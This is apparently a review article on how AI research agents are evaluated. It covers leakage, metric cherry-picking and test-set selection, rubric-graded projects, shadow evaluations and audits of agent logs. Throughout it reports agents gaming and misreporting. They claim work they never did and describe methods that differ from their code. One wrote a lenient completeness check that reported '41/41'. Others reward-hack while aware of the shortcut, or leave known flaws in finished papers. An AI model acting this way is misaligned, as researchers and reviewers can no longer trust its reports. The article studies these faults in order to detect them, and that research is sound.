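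Luo and colleagues therefore found no leakage of the kind they were looking for. Some public accounts go further than the results. In the talk *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, Kasirzadeh (2025) said that the systems do look at test data during training. NDTV reported in May 2026, in *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, that the agents fabricated results when experiments went badly. In the cases the study describes, the systems did compute their numbers, but on different data from those named in the resulting paper. This is closer to misattribution than to fabrication, although it misleads readers just as badly.

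The method could also have missed some leakage. Eight of Agent Laboratory's runs scored below 57%, not much better than guessing. An agent can tune such a weak model on the test data and still score far below the limit.

### Reporting the flattering metric

The third experiment gave the systems two new metrics. Shape-weighted accuracy gives more weight to rows with more kinds of shape:

$$\text{SWA} = \frac{\sum_i s_i c_i}{\sum_i s_i}$$

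where $s_i$ is the number of different shapes in row $i$, and $c_i$ is 1 if the model classifies that row correctly and 0 if it doesn't. If a model gets a row with four shapes right and a row with one shape wrong, it scores 4/5, or 80%, where plain accuracy would be 50%. Colour-weighted accuracy does the same with colours.

On clean data, the two metrics give almost the same score. The team then mislabelled some of the test rows with the most shapes, which lowered the shape-weighted score of a simple baseline model to 68.0% and left its colour-weighted score at 71.5%. In other runs they mislabelled rows with the most colours, and the baseline's shape-weighted score was 66.6% and its colour-weighted score was 61.6%. A system could therefore make its results look better by reporting only the higher score.

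Neither system did this consistently. When the instructions listed the shape metric first, Agent Laboratory reported only that metric in all 20 runs, including the ten where it was the less flattering one. When the colour metric came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. Agent Laboratory chose its metrics while planning, before it had any scores. AI Scientist v2 reported both metrics in 22 of its 40 runs, but in 16 it reported neither and used others, some of which it invented. Luo and colleagues found no evidence of intentional misuse here, but nobody could explain the systems' choices.

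### Picking the winner after the test

Suppose a system tries five methods, all of which would be right 71% of the time on new data. It scores each on the same 200 test examples.

| Method | Validation score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 74% | 69% |
| B | 72% | 71% |
| C | 71% | 75% |
| D | 70% | 68% |
| E | 68% | 72% |

An honest researcher would choose A from the validation scores and report 69%. If the system looks at the test scores first, it chooses C, writes a paper explaining why C was a promising idea, reports 75%, and leaves out the other four methods. The paper is accurate except that it implies C was the plan all along, but the extra four points are luck and will disappear on new data.

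The study used 10,000 test examples, so luck would add only about half a point to the best score among five equally good methods. Luck adds more when a system tries more methods, as in the many-analyst experiments, or tests them on a small subset, as both of these systems sometimes did.

The team picked five candidates from each of 20 projects, ranked in the same order on every score. They then made a second version with the test scores reversed, so that the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. Each system's selection step chose a winner 200 times from each version. If it had ignored the test scores, its choices would have been about the same in both.

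| Rank on training and validation | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

This is the clearest result of the four, especially for AI Scientist v2, which chose the worst-ranked candidate about half the time when that candidate had the highest test score. Once test scores influence the choice, they no longer measure performance on unseen data. This is true even though a careful person might also hesitate to choose a model with excellent validation scores and a terrible test score, because it looks broken. The experiment covers only the selection step, so it doesn't show how much the scores in finished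 papers were inflated.

This fault looks fairly simple to fix. The harness passes test scores to the step that picks the winner, and a developer could withhold them until the choice is final.

### Auditing with and without the logs

To test whether a reviewer could catch these faults, the team assembled 200 projects for each fault, half with it and half without, and used a language model, a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge them. The model was given the task description and the paper in one condition, and the logs and code as well in the other. Both conditions included a list of signs to look for.

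| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Faults caught | False alarms | Accuracy, with logs and code | Faults caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark choice | 57.5% | 67% | 52% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 47% | 56% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 42% | 44% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection after the test | 53.5% | 32% | 25% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
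| Overall | 51.4% | 47% | 44% | 74.0% | 78% | 30% |

With only the papers, the auditor's accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. Adding logs and code improved accuracy for every fault, most of all for leakage. The study reports p-values below 0.0000001 for all four improvements. However, with 200 projects per condition, the accuracies in the table give p-values nearer 0.002 for benchmark choice and 0.001 for selection. This is weaker evidence, but the improvements are still unlikely to be due to chance.

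Part of the contrast comes from how the team built the test set. Leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in the systems' real output, so the researchers inserted them by hand. They describe inserting leakage by changing the code and the logs. If they left the paper unchanged, an auditor who read only the paper had nothing to find, which makes the result for leakage close to guaranteed. The result is still informative, because real leakage may leave no trace in a paper either. No human reviewers took part, and the experiment did not separate the benefit of the logs from that of the code.

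An accuracy of 74% is also too low to justify rejecting papers on the auditor's judgment alone. If 100 of every 1,000 submissions had one of these faults, an auditor with logs and code would flag about 78 of them, along with 270 sound papers, so fewer than one in four flagged papers would be faulty. An editor could still use such an auditor to decide which papers a person should read closely.

### What the researchers ask for and how the developers reply

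Luo and colleagues want journals and conferences to require the complete logs and code with every AI-generated manuscript, because current review concentrates on the final text. They ask developers to check their own systems for these faults, release the source code and keep thorough records of each run. They concede that their methods may miss faults that never show up in a log. An author could also get around a submission rule by running a system ten times and submitting only the log of the best run.

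Shah presented the work at a research integrity conference in Vancouver, and the press reported the developers' replies in May 2026. According to NDTV, citing *Science*, Samuel Schmidgall, a co-developer of Agent Laboratory, thinks the core findings are "worth taking seriously". He also pointed out that such systems carry many disclaimers saying that humans need to oversee every stage. Jeff Clune, a co-developer of AI Scientist v2, said his team does not advocate publishing the systems' output as is.

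Both replies fairly describe what the tools are for. But they rely on a human check, and the audit suggests that reading the finished paper may be a very poor one. A person would have to go through the code and logs of each run, which removes much of the appeal of a system that works from idea to paper on its own. Schmidgall has since co-led a project that addresses part of the problem by having its agents keep a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to the files behind them (Maier, 2026, *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*).

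### Have newer agents improved?

Both systems predate the models of 2026. In these experiments, AI Scientist v2 wrote its code with o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the four tests on newer agents, but two later studies use a similar design and several others reach similar conclusions. Qubit's *Magyar kutató figyelmeztet* (2026) reports another experiment by Kasirzadeh, Shah and a colleague, in which agents running on newer models noticed manipulated data in 6% of 450 runs. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reports that a larger assessment of AI-generated papers found integrity defects in 114 of 135.

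The closest match is *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026), which planted shortcuts in invented prediction tasks. In one task, many rows of data come from the same source, such as a single device, and each source shifts its values by a fixed amount. An agent that looks up the shift for each source it has already seen gets an excellent score on the public test, which contains the same sources, but fails on a hidden test with new ones.

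Seven agents took part, running on models such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. AI judges classed 57.1% of the submitted solutions as reward hacking, meaning they raised the score without achieving the intended goal. Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, 76.1%. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, 20.8%, partly because it logged no experiments in more than half of its runs. When the instructions explicitly warned against such shortcuts, the overall rate fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%. The rate without the warning is harder to interpret, because those instructions asked only for the best score, and using a source's identity to predict its values is not obviously cheating. In the third task, where the labels were random and no honest method could beat 50%, only 16.3% of solutions counted as reward hacking.

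An explicit rule worked much better in *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a test with medical data. The agents had to predict which hospital patients would die, and some of the available variables, such as the length of the stay, become known only after the prediction. (Using them is a different kind of leakage from training on test data.) GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek Flash each used such variables in ten out of ten runs. When told to use only what is known at admission, neither used them in any of ten runs. Two models tested a month earlier had broken the same rule, one in nine of ten runs and the other in four, though the full logs of those runs don't survive.

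The warning that Prasad and colleagues used in the first study also named specific shortcuts, including duplicated data and overlapping sources, so vague wording doesn't explain why it had so little effect. The two studies used different models and tasks, and either could explain the difference in their results.

### Does "misconduct" fit?

Rules on research misconduct usually distinguish it from honest error by what the researcher knew or intended. NDTV describes the two systems as having engaged in misconduct. In the same report, Shah says they "engaged in acts that aren't acceptable in research", which describes their behaviour but not their motive.

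The experiments give some reason for that caution. Agent Laboratory picked the first items on a list even when this brought it no advantage. In the medical test, Bao and colleagues also ran a simple procedure that contains no language model and repeatedly adds whichever variable improves the score most. This procedure cannot intend to deceive, but it chose the forbidden variables too, so rewarding a score can be enough to produce the fault.

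Newer agents complicate this because they often write down that something is wrong. Prasad and colleagues found that six of the seven agents showed awareness of the shortcut in at least 88% of the runs that both judges classed as reward hacking. In 34.7% of its reward-hacking runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly questioned whether its method was valid and submitted the solution anyway. If a person did that, it would be hard to call it an honest error. But DeepSeek V4 Pro mostly presented the shortcut as a successful strategy, which suggests that it was pursuing the score it had been given and wasn't hiding anything. Awareness of a shortcut is evidence that the agent had the information it needed to stop, but it doesn't establish that the agent intended to deceive.

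The word "misconduct" fits the finished paper better than it fits the agent. If a scientist knowingly presented a self-made dataset as the official one, colleagues would call it falsification. Readers are misled in the same way when an agent writes the code. *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research*, an article in the *Hastings Center Report*, warns of "responsibility gaps", where nobody answers for such a result. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, argues that agents cannot be morally responsible, so the scientists who use them must oversee the work, disclose the agent's part in it and answer questions about it. On that view, an author who didn't know about the swapped dataset could still be at fault, since a score of 100% on a task with a reference score of 80% was reason enough to check the code.

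## Whole projects judged by the scientists who set the question

When an agent takes on an open research question, there is no known answer to check its result against, and no program can score its attempts. A paper on a new way to simulate plasma may be wrong, or correct but trivial, and only someone who knows the field can tell. Two research groups have therefore relied on the scientists who set the questions. One group had them write down, before any agent started, what a successful paper would have to contain. The other gave agents the questions behind unpublished papers and had the scientists who wrote those papers review the results.

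### Why peer review is a weak test of agents

An easier option is to send an agent's paper to a conference for blind review. The developers of AI Scientist v2 submitted three of its manuscripts to a workshop in 2025. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and they withdrew it as agreed beforehand. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a result is weak evidence of how reliably a system does good research.

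Part of the problem is chance. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. (If each committee accepts a quarter of the papers and the other rejects half of those, they disagree on two eighths, or a quarter, of all papers.) NeurIPS also doesn't expect reviewers to verify every line, so faults in the code can easily go unnoticed.

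Agents also make papers cheap to produce, so a developer can submit many and announce only the one that is accepted. This selective reporting is similar to p-hacking.

### Conditions written before the work

For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) recruited ten scientists, nearly all with links to US Department of Energy national laboratories. The scientists chose papers of their own and proposed a follow-up to each that nobody had published but that would deserve publication if done well. Their 15 research directions cover fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. In some, the agent must beat an existing method. About half are exploratory, and the agent must first work out which experiment would answer the question. One example is finding out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails.

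The scientists also stated what a follow-up would have to show. Claude Opus 5 turned their statements into a task description and two rubrics (lists of grading criteria), and the scientists then made 112 edits. One draft asked for improvement on a "vast majority" of five test functions. The edited task asks for a large speed-up on at least four, defined as matching the older methods' final accuracy with at most half the measurements.

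Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, internet access and the full list of conditions it had to meet. It had to return a paper, the code behind it and the logs. There was no time limit, and the average run took about 14 hours. When an agent stopped, the team relaunched it to review its own work, for up to five rounds.

A submission had to pass three gates by meeting every criterion in each. The integrity gate covered whether the code and logs supported the paper's claims. The completeness gate covered the required files and contents, and the last gate was the scientist's own standard for success. GPT-6 Astra graded each submission four times, and a criterion counted as met only if it was judged met in at least three of the gradings.

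Nine agents attempted all 15 directions. The last column of the table shows how many papers met at least 90% of the criteria for the scientist's bar.

| Agent | Integrity criteria met | Papers passing integrity | Completeness and bar criteria met | Papers close to the bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 11 of 15 | 83.6% | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 4 | 80.0% | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 6 | 74.9% | 3 |
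| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 0 | 71.0% | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 0 | 60.2% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.7% | 0 | 51.8% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 0 | 66.8% | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 0 | 52.9% | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 0 | 44.3% | 0 |

None of the 135 papers passed all three gates, and 114 failed the integrity gate. The only complete paper, written by GPT-6 Astra, also passed the integrity gate but did not meet the scientist's standard.

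### What went wrong in the 114 papers

Most of the integrity faults were papers misdescribing the work the agent had done. In 90 papers the description did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not completed. (One paper can have several faults.) Only two papers presented results as computed when they had been typed directly into the code.

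Lee and colleagues call the 114 papers "not honest", a stronger claim than their criteria support. A paper fails if it has even one mismatch, which may come from a careless description of a sound experiment. False claims of completed work are harder to excuse, and they appeared in half of all submissions.

The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, largely avoided these mistakes. None of its 15 papers conflicted with its code or reported numbers that contradicted the evidence. One falsely claimed that work had been completed, and one used held-out test data during development. The published breakdown does not explain at least two of the agent's four integrity failures.

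### Why an agent with 98% can score zero

GPT-6 Astra met 97.77% of the integrity criteria, yet four of its 15 papers failed that gate, because one unmet criterion fails a paper. If each paper faced 14 integrity criteria and Astra met each one independently at this rate, the share of papers with no failure would be

$$0.9777^{14} \approx 0.73$$

which is close to the 11 of 15 that passed. On completeness and the scientist's bar, Astra met 83.62% of the criteria. With 20 such criteria, the same calculation gives about 3% of papers, and there would be only a 35% chance of seeing even one clean paper in 15. An agent that gets five in six criteria right will therefore usually score zero.

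If the pass mark for each gate is lowered to 90% of the criteria, 13 of Astra's papers pass on integrity, eight on completeness and four on the scientist's bar. None of the bottom six agents' 90 papers met even 90% of the integrity criteria, so strict grading doesn't explain their results.

The scientists called these conditions necessary, which is a reason for the all-or-nothing rule. But many failures involved record-keeping. Of the 135 submissions, 128 did not adequately provide required files or records, such as a plan timestamped before the experiments or a training log for every repeat. A missing plan makes a result harder to trust but doesn't make it wrong. The judge flagged 83 papers for missing the scientific targets, so the other 52 fell short on something else.

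Nobody had pursued these directions before, so there is also no human result to compare with, and nobody knows whether every target can be reached. No human team has worked under the same rubrics, and many published papers might fail if they had to meet every condition.

To check the grading, Lee and colleagues showed the scientists anonymised papers by three of the agents. The AI judge agreed with all 41 of the scientists' judgements on whether a paper had met its research direction. The scientists also listed 133 major weaknesses they would raise as reviewers. The rubrics covered 94% of these, and the judge agreed with the scientists on 83% of those covered. Coverage fell to 75% and agreement to 64% on how the work compared with the scientist's own paper. One scientist complained that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how it motivated the new method, but the judge had rated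 the paper's use of earlier work as substantive.

This comparison starts from the scientists' criticisms, so a judge that failed every paper would also have done well on it. It gives good reason to believe the judge when it fails a paper, but doesn't show that it would recognise a successful one. GPT-6 Astra also graded its own submissions, which is a reason for some caution about its lead.

### The "41/41" checker and the audited logs

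Lee and colleagues examined 64 logs to learn why agents with ample time and a full list of conditions still fell short. In one project, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of a mathematical function at two settings, 6 and 7, but the script that launched the experiments included these families only at setting 7. Fable then wrote a program to check that every run had finished, using the list of runs in the launch script instead of the plan. The program reported "41/41" runs complete, although the four planned runs at setting 6 had never started. Fable relied on the same program in later reviews, so those runs were still missing at the end of the project.

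Claude Opus 4.8 made a similar mistake in a quantum-computing project that required results for four benchmarks on two hardware layouts. Its check listed all eight combinations but tested only the four for the second layout, and the agent then reported that all eight had passed. An agent can repeat a check like this many times without finding the omission, because the check leaves out the same things as the work.

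The audit calls this lenient self-verification. It also counted insufficient backtracking, where an agent notices an unmet requirement and reports it instead of fixing it, and self-directed scope reduction, where an agent replaces required work with something smaller without permission. Claude Opus 5 first searched the logs for these three behaviours, which the team had chosen in advance. Three authors then checked each verdict. They agreed on 156 of 192 and settled the rest by discussion.

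| Agent | Logs | Lenient self-verification | Insufficient backtracking | Scope reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 14 | 14 | 5 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11 | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 64 | 58 | 34 | 21 |

The total of 58 counts logs with at least one lenient check, and a log can contain thousands of steps, so it doesn't show that most checks were poor. The difference between agents is more informative, since all six logs without lenient self-verification came from GPT-5.6 Sol. The paper says that the sample spans all nine agents, but its list of cases includes only seven. Logs from GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are missing because the team drew the sample from an earlier set of 105 submissions.

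Some of the marked decisions were defensible. In one project, Claude Opus 4.8 ran a comparison method once instead of the required ten times because the method gives the same result every time, and the audit recorded this as scope reduction. In another, GPT-5.6 Sol tried at length to improve a new model of atomic forces, but the model missed its target for data efficiency and did worse than the old one on three further metals. GPT-5.6 Sol reported these shortfalls in its paper. The audit classed this as insufficient backtracking, since the task asked for a method that worked. But reporting a failed idea openly is good scientific practice, and it is hard to say that an agent gave up too early when nobody knows whether the target is reachable.

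When two agents worked on the same research direction, the one that took longer met fewer criteria in about two-thirds of comparisons, largely because the slowest agents were also among the weakest. Each agent did no better or worse on the projects it spent more time on.

### Shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues introduced a method they call shadow evaluation. An agent receives the central question of a paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors review the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. Because the paper isn't public, the agent can't look up the findings, and its reviewers have already spent months on the same question.

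The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One, partly from the UK AI Security Institute, is about whether developers can break a language model's persona down into traits and control them by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The other, led from the University of Toronto, is about models that make predictions from tables of data. Their accuracy can drop without warning when new data differ from the old, and the task was to design an alarm that detects this before anyone knows the right answers.

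Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question in OpenClaw, an open-source harness. It had access to the open web and several AI reviewing tools, along with $3,000 of credits for model use and a separate computing budget. The deadline was five days, but the team extended it by a day when both agents submitted drafts that their own AI reviewer had rated "Weak Reject". The team also fixed a software fault and asked for a more readable rewrite, but did not help with the research itself.

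The authors rejected both papers. The one on personas scored 2 out of 6 ("Reject"), and the one on tabular models scored 1 ("Strong Reject").

In the tabular project, the agent tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked well enough, and concluded that no internal signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent instead recommended an alarm based on the model's outputs, a method Nguyen recognised as already published. The alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes in the data and 0.60 on real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

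David Africa, who reviewed the persona paper, objected that the agent had hand-picked the five main traits it studied, such as cheerfulness and verbosity. The agent measured them mainly by counting words from a list for each trait. A model trained on cheerful text could therefore score as cheerful just by copying the text's vocabulary.

The agents did better on the parts of research that resemble software engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented machines that kept crashing and produced complete manuscripts. Both reviewers were impressed by the literature review and noted that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own. Africa also found it interesting that training a model only on the style of misaligned answers did not make it behave badly in general. Before the runs, the team surveyed twelve of the paper's coauthors. Their median estimate was a 30% chance of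 a weak accept or better, and most expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors, which never happened.

### Five causes of failure

Kirgis and colleagues use the logs to identify five causes of failure: poor judgement about what makes research publishable, a lack of creative problem solving, ineffective backtracking, poor awareness of resources, and instruction drift, in which an agent gradually stops following its instructions.

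The persona agent had planned to spend about 42 hours comparing three methods, but it tried one, saw some encouraging results and stopped exploring after five hours. The tabular agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, mostly on small or artificial datasets. It still had well over 100 hours left and could have started a subagent (a second copy of itself) with no memory of the failures. Instead it wrote a paper arguing that the task could not be done. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment may have encouraged this choice by requiring a paper and offering no way to abstain.

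Feedback didn't change the direction of either project. Across 15 rounds, the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside reviewing tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

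Both agents finished with more than half of their model credits unspent, although they could check the balance at any time. One never used the single paid review it had received. Both papers ran past the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

Kirgis and colleagues found no case in the logs of an agent hiding or misrepresenting results to make its paper more compelling. Five times, a subagent invented or misstated a result, but the main agent caught the error each time. But the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, failed the integrity gate on all 15 of its papers in the test by Lee and colleagues.

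Much of this contrast probably comes from differences in the standards. Lee's team counted any mismatch between a paper and its code, while Kirgis's team looked for misrepresentation that helped the paper's case. The instructions also differed, since the main agent in the shadow evaluations was told to double-check its subagents' work. Two papers are also too few to show that fabrication is rare.

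### A repeat with another model

To find out whether OpenClaw had caused the weak results, the team repeated the tabular project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, with the same limits on time and model credits. The earlier runs had underspent, but this one used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money testing hypotheses and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing. The agent found a real dataset in which the data had changed over time or place, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial changes. But its experiments were again too small, and Kirgis and colleagues saw no new contribution. They give no review score for this paper, so their own assessment is the only evidence that it was as weak as the others.

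### Objections and replies

Two papers are a very small sample, and there were only five runs even counting the pilots and the repeat. Kirgis and colleagues accept this and plan more, but they say that the same failures appeared in every run and that detailed expert reviews take too much time for large samples. Five runs can show that a failure is not a freak event, but they are too few to estimate how often it will happen.

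The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the question in their own way. There are signs that this affected their reviews. In a side comment that he said he would leave out of a real review, Africa wrote that "this paper basically misses the point of our paper". The agent had never seen that paper, so it would be unfair to mark it down for this. But his main objections, such as the hand-picked traits, don't depend on his own method, and the agent's AI reviewer had raised several of them. Kirgis and colleagues add that both papers were plainly poor, and they have released material from the runs so that other experts can judge for themselves.

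Kapoor and Narayanan are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves at a runaway pace, and in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), an essay on the study, they concede that this view could influence the research. They sought out collaborators who don't all share it, published the resulting disagreements, and want "adversarial collaborators" in the core team for later rounds. The coauthors disagree, for example, about why the agents failed. Some think the agents lacked creativity, while others think they settled on an early belief and could not abandon it.

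A reader of the essay also objected that budgeting time and deciding when work is good enough may depend on the harness as much as on the model. A fault in OpenClaw supports this objection. It forced 14 resets in the tabular run and five in the persona run, and the agent lost some of its working memory each time. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the two papers had the same kinds of faults despite the different number of resets, and that the repeat in Codex failed in similar ways. A broken harness is therefore an unlikely explanation for the rejections, but a better one might still help, as most of the coauthors they surveyed thought.

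It is also unclear whether six days is a fair allowance for a question that took people months. The team responds that the agents left most of their model credits unspent and that the reviewers objected mainly to the choice of experiments. This is a good reply for the two main runs but a weaker one for the repeat, where the agent had already used most of its credits when it began to scale up a candidate solution.

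### Finished research as a test

*FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 tasks built from research that 42 physicists had already completed. The agent receives a brief like one a supervisor might give at the start of a project, with no method specified, and must produce numerical results and a paper. A program compares the numbers with the original physicist's results. An AI judge then grades the paper and the agent's log against a rubric that the same physicist wrote.

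The rubrics separate essential criteria, which the team calls blockers, from criteria of quality. An agent passes if its numbers are right and it satisfies every blocker. Only then does it receive a quality score,

$$S = 100 \times \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{2 \sum_i w_i}$$

where $s_i$ is 0, 1 or 2 depending on how fully the paper meets criterion $i$, and $w_i$ is the importance that the physicist gave it. A paper that half meets a criterion of weight 8 and fully meets one of weight 2 scores 60. If *Into the Unknown* had used such a rule, an untidy but correct paper could have passed with a low mark.

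Each model attempted every task three times. Across 22 models in 26 configurations, none passed more than 46 of its 168 attempts, or 27%. These failures are easier to interpret than the zero in *Into the Unknown*, because a physicist had already reached each result. The original projects took about 270 days on average, so the agents were attempting in one run work that had taken a person months.

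| Design | Who judges the work | Has anyone reached the goal? | Projects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind peer review | Assigned reviewers | No | Any number | Chance, and selective submission |
| Shadow evaluation | Authors of an unpublished paper on the question | Yes, in their own way | 2 | Reviewers are not blind |
| *Into the Unknown* | AI judge with scientists' conditions | No | 15 | Targets may be out of reach |
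| *FrontierPhysics* | Program and AI judge with physicists' criteria | Yes | 56 | Needs a known numerical answer |

The four designs have different limitations. *FrontierPhysics* can check an answer precisely, but only for questions that somebody has already answered, and the research behind 18 of its tasks is already published. *Into the Unknown* covers questions that nobody has answered, but its judge can recognise only the strengths that the scientists thought to list. Only the human reviewers in a shadow evaluation could point out, without a written criterion, that a conclusion doesn't follow or that a supposedly new method already exists. Shadow evaluation is therefore better for learning why projects fail, while the two larger tests are better for comparing agents.

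### How quickly the results age

How often agents pass an integrity check depends heavily on the model, so results from older agents can be a poor guide to newer ones. In *Into the Unknown*, 6 of the 105 papers by the seven older agents passed the integrity gate, compared with 15 of the 30 by the two newest, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

The share of criteria that the papers missed fell proportionally more for integrity than for completeness and the scientist's bar. From Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5, it fell from 35% to 10% for integrity and from 40% to 20% for completeness and the scientist's bar. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, it fell from 11% to 2% and from 25% to 16%, respectively. Newer models were not always better, since Claude Opus 5 met fewer integrity criteria than Opus 4.8.

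The shadow evaluations used Claude Opus 4.8, so their findings about ignored page limits and unspent budgets may already be out of date. The finding about judgement has held up better so far. You et al. had physicists review all 168 of GPT-6 Astra's attempts by hand. The physicists found that the main weaknesses were insufficiently rigorous reasoning and limited expert intuition, and that gaps in knowledge and errors of execution mattered less.

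## Studies of the step-by-step logs

Researchers can learn why a project failed by reading its log, as they did in the shadow evaluations and *Into the Unknown*. To learn which failures are common, they have to read many logs and sort what they find into categories. The resulting counts depend heavily on how they do the sorting.

### What a log adds to the finished report

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which DeepSeek V4 Pro analysed two historical texts on heredity. The agent reported that, as a robustness check, it had catalogued 30 remarks about environment in one text and 14 claims about heredity in the other. The code contained no such catalogue, only 21 scores that the agent had assigned by hand. An AI grader that did not compare the report with the code gave the work full marks.

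The code can also show that a real result came from an unfair test. In a forecasting project, MiniMax-M3 reported that a simple model was about eight times as accurate as a neural network. Its code had given only the simple model recent values of the quantity being predicted, which turned out to be the most useful information available.

Logs also record the order of events, including abandoned attempts and when an agent first noticed a problem. A reader can therefore tell whether an agent missed a flaw or saw it and carried on.

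### Sorting 800 runs into 45 patterns

Fei and colleagues built AutoResearchEval, released in August 2026, from 100 published studies in seven domains: biology, chemistry, geophysics, materials science, medicine, physics and scientific computing. For each study, the agent was told what the field had believed and what remained unexplained, but not the study's method or conclusion. Thirty tasks had a measurable target and 70 were open-ended.

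Eight combinations of harness and model attempted every task once, with a limit of four hours. Six models ran in Claude Code: Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, MiniMax-M3 and Qwen3.7-Max. GPT-5 mini ran in Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash in Gemini CLI. This produced 800 runs with an average of 92 steps each.

Experts read complete runs without a checklist, noted what went wrong and grouped their notes into patterns. They stopped at 45 patterns, when further reading turned up nothing new. Each pattern belongs to a stage of the research, from forming the idea to reviewing the paper, and has one of four root causes. Grounding failures are claims that don't match the code, data or sources. Failures of depth include shallow searching and an inability to change course. Failures of integrity include shortcuts and overclaiming. Engineering faults include crashes and unreadable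 files.

An AI annotator based on Claude Opus 5 then examined all 800 runs. It could open the logs, code and data, and rerun calculations that needed little compute. It described each problem in its own words, and a second pass matched the problems to the 45 patterns. Counting each pattern at most once per run gave a total of 12,712, or about 16 per run.

| Pattern | Stage | Root cause | Share of runs |
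|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a serious flaw in its own review and leaves it | Review | Depth | 82.5% |
| Overclaims and plays down negative results | Writing | Integrity | 78.1% |
| Draws a conclusion that the method does not support | Analysis | Grounding | 77.5% |
| Describes a method that differs from the code | Execution | Grounding | 72.1% |
| Validates a result in a circular way | Execution | Integrity | 69.0% |
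| Uses a measure that misses the research goal | Ideation | Integrity | 68.1% |
| Misses a fatal flaw in the final review | Review | Depth | 62.8% |
| Invents results during the analysis | Analysis | Grounding | 15.6% |

(The first seven rows are the most frequent patterns, and the last is there for comparison.)

Engineering faults made up only 7.9% of the failures, so agents usually got something to run, but what they ran often didn't support what they wrote. Fei and colleagues attribute most of the remaining failures to a missing "metacognitive loop", meaning that agents don't check their results against the evidence, revise those that fail, or question how they reached them.

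### A broken baseline in the abstract

One agent had to find out whether a simple, interpretable model could forecast a building's heating and cooling load as well as a neural network. It downloaded real energy data, kept the later period for testing, and trained both kinds of model. The simple model's error was 22.4% lower than the network's.

But the network had barely learned anything. Its $R^2$ was 0.076, where 1 is a perfect forecast and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. The agent noted that such networks typically score above 0.6. In the review at the end of its paper, it wrote that the baseline was almost certainly broken and that "the headline finding is therefore uninterpretable". It could have retrained the network or added a comparison with a trivial forecast, which would have taken one line of code, but it did neither and left the 22.4% figure in the opening of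 the abstract.

This is an example of the most frequent pattern, and it is a serious fault in a paper. The rate of 82.5% is harder to interpret, because the published instructions required every agent to finish by appending a peer review that named its paper's weakest point, but did not require it to revise the paper afterwards. They did include a note elsewhere to hedge the one-sentence conclusion if the evidence was weak. An agent that followed the instructions would therefore often leave a known flaw in a finished paper. The rate might have been much lower if the prompt had also required revisions.

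### How reliable the counts are

To validate the annotator, three experts labelled 50 of the runs. Researchers usually report such agreement as Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

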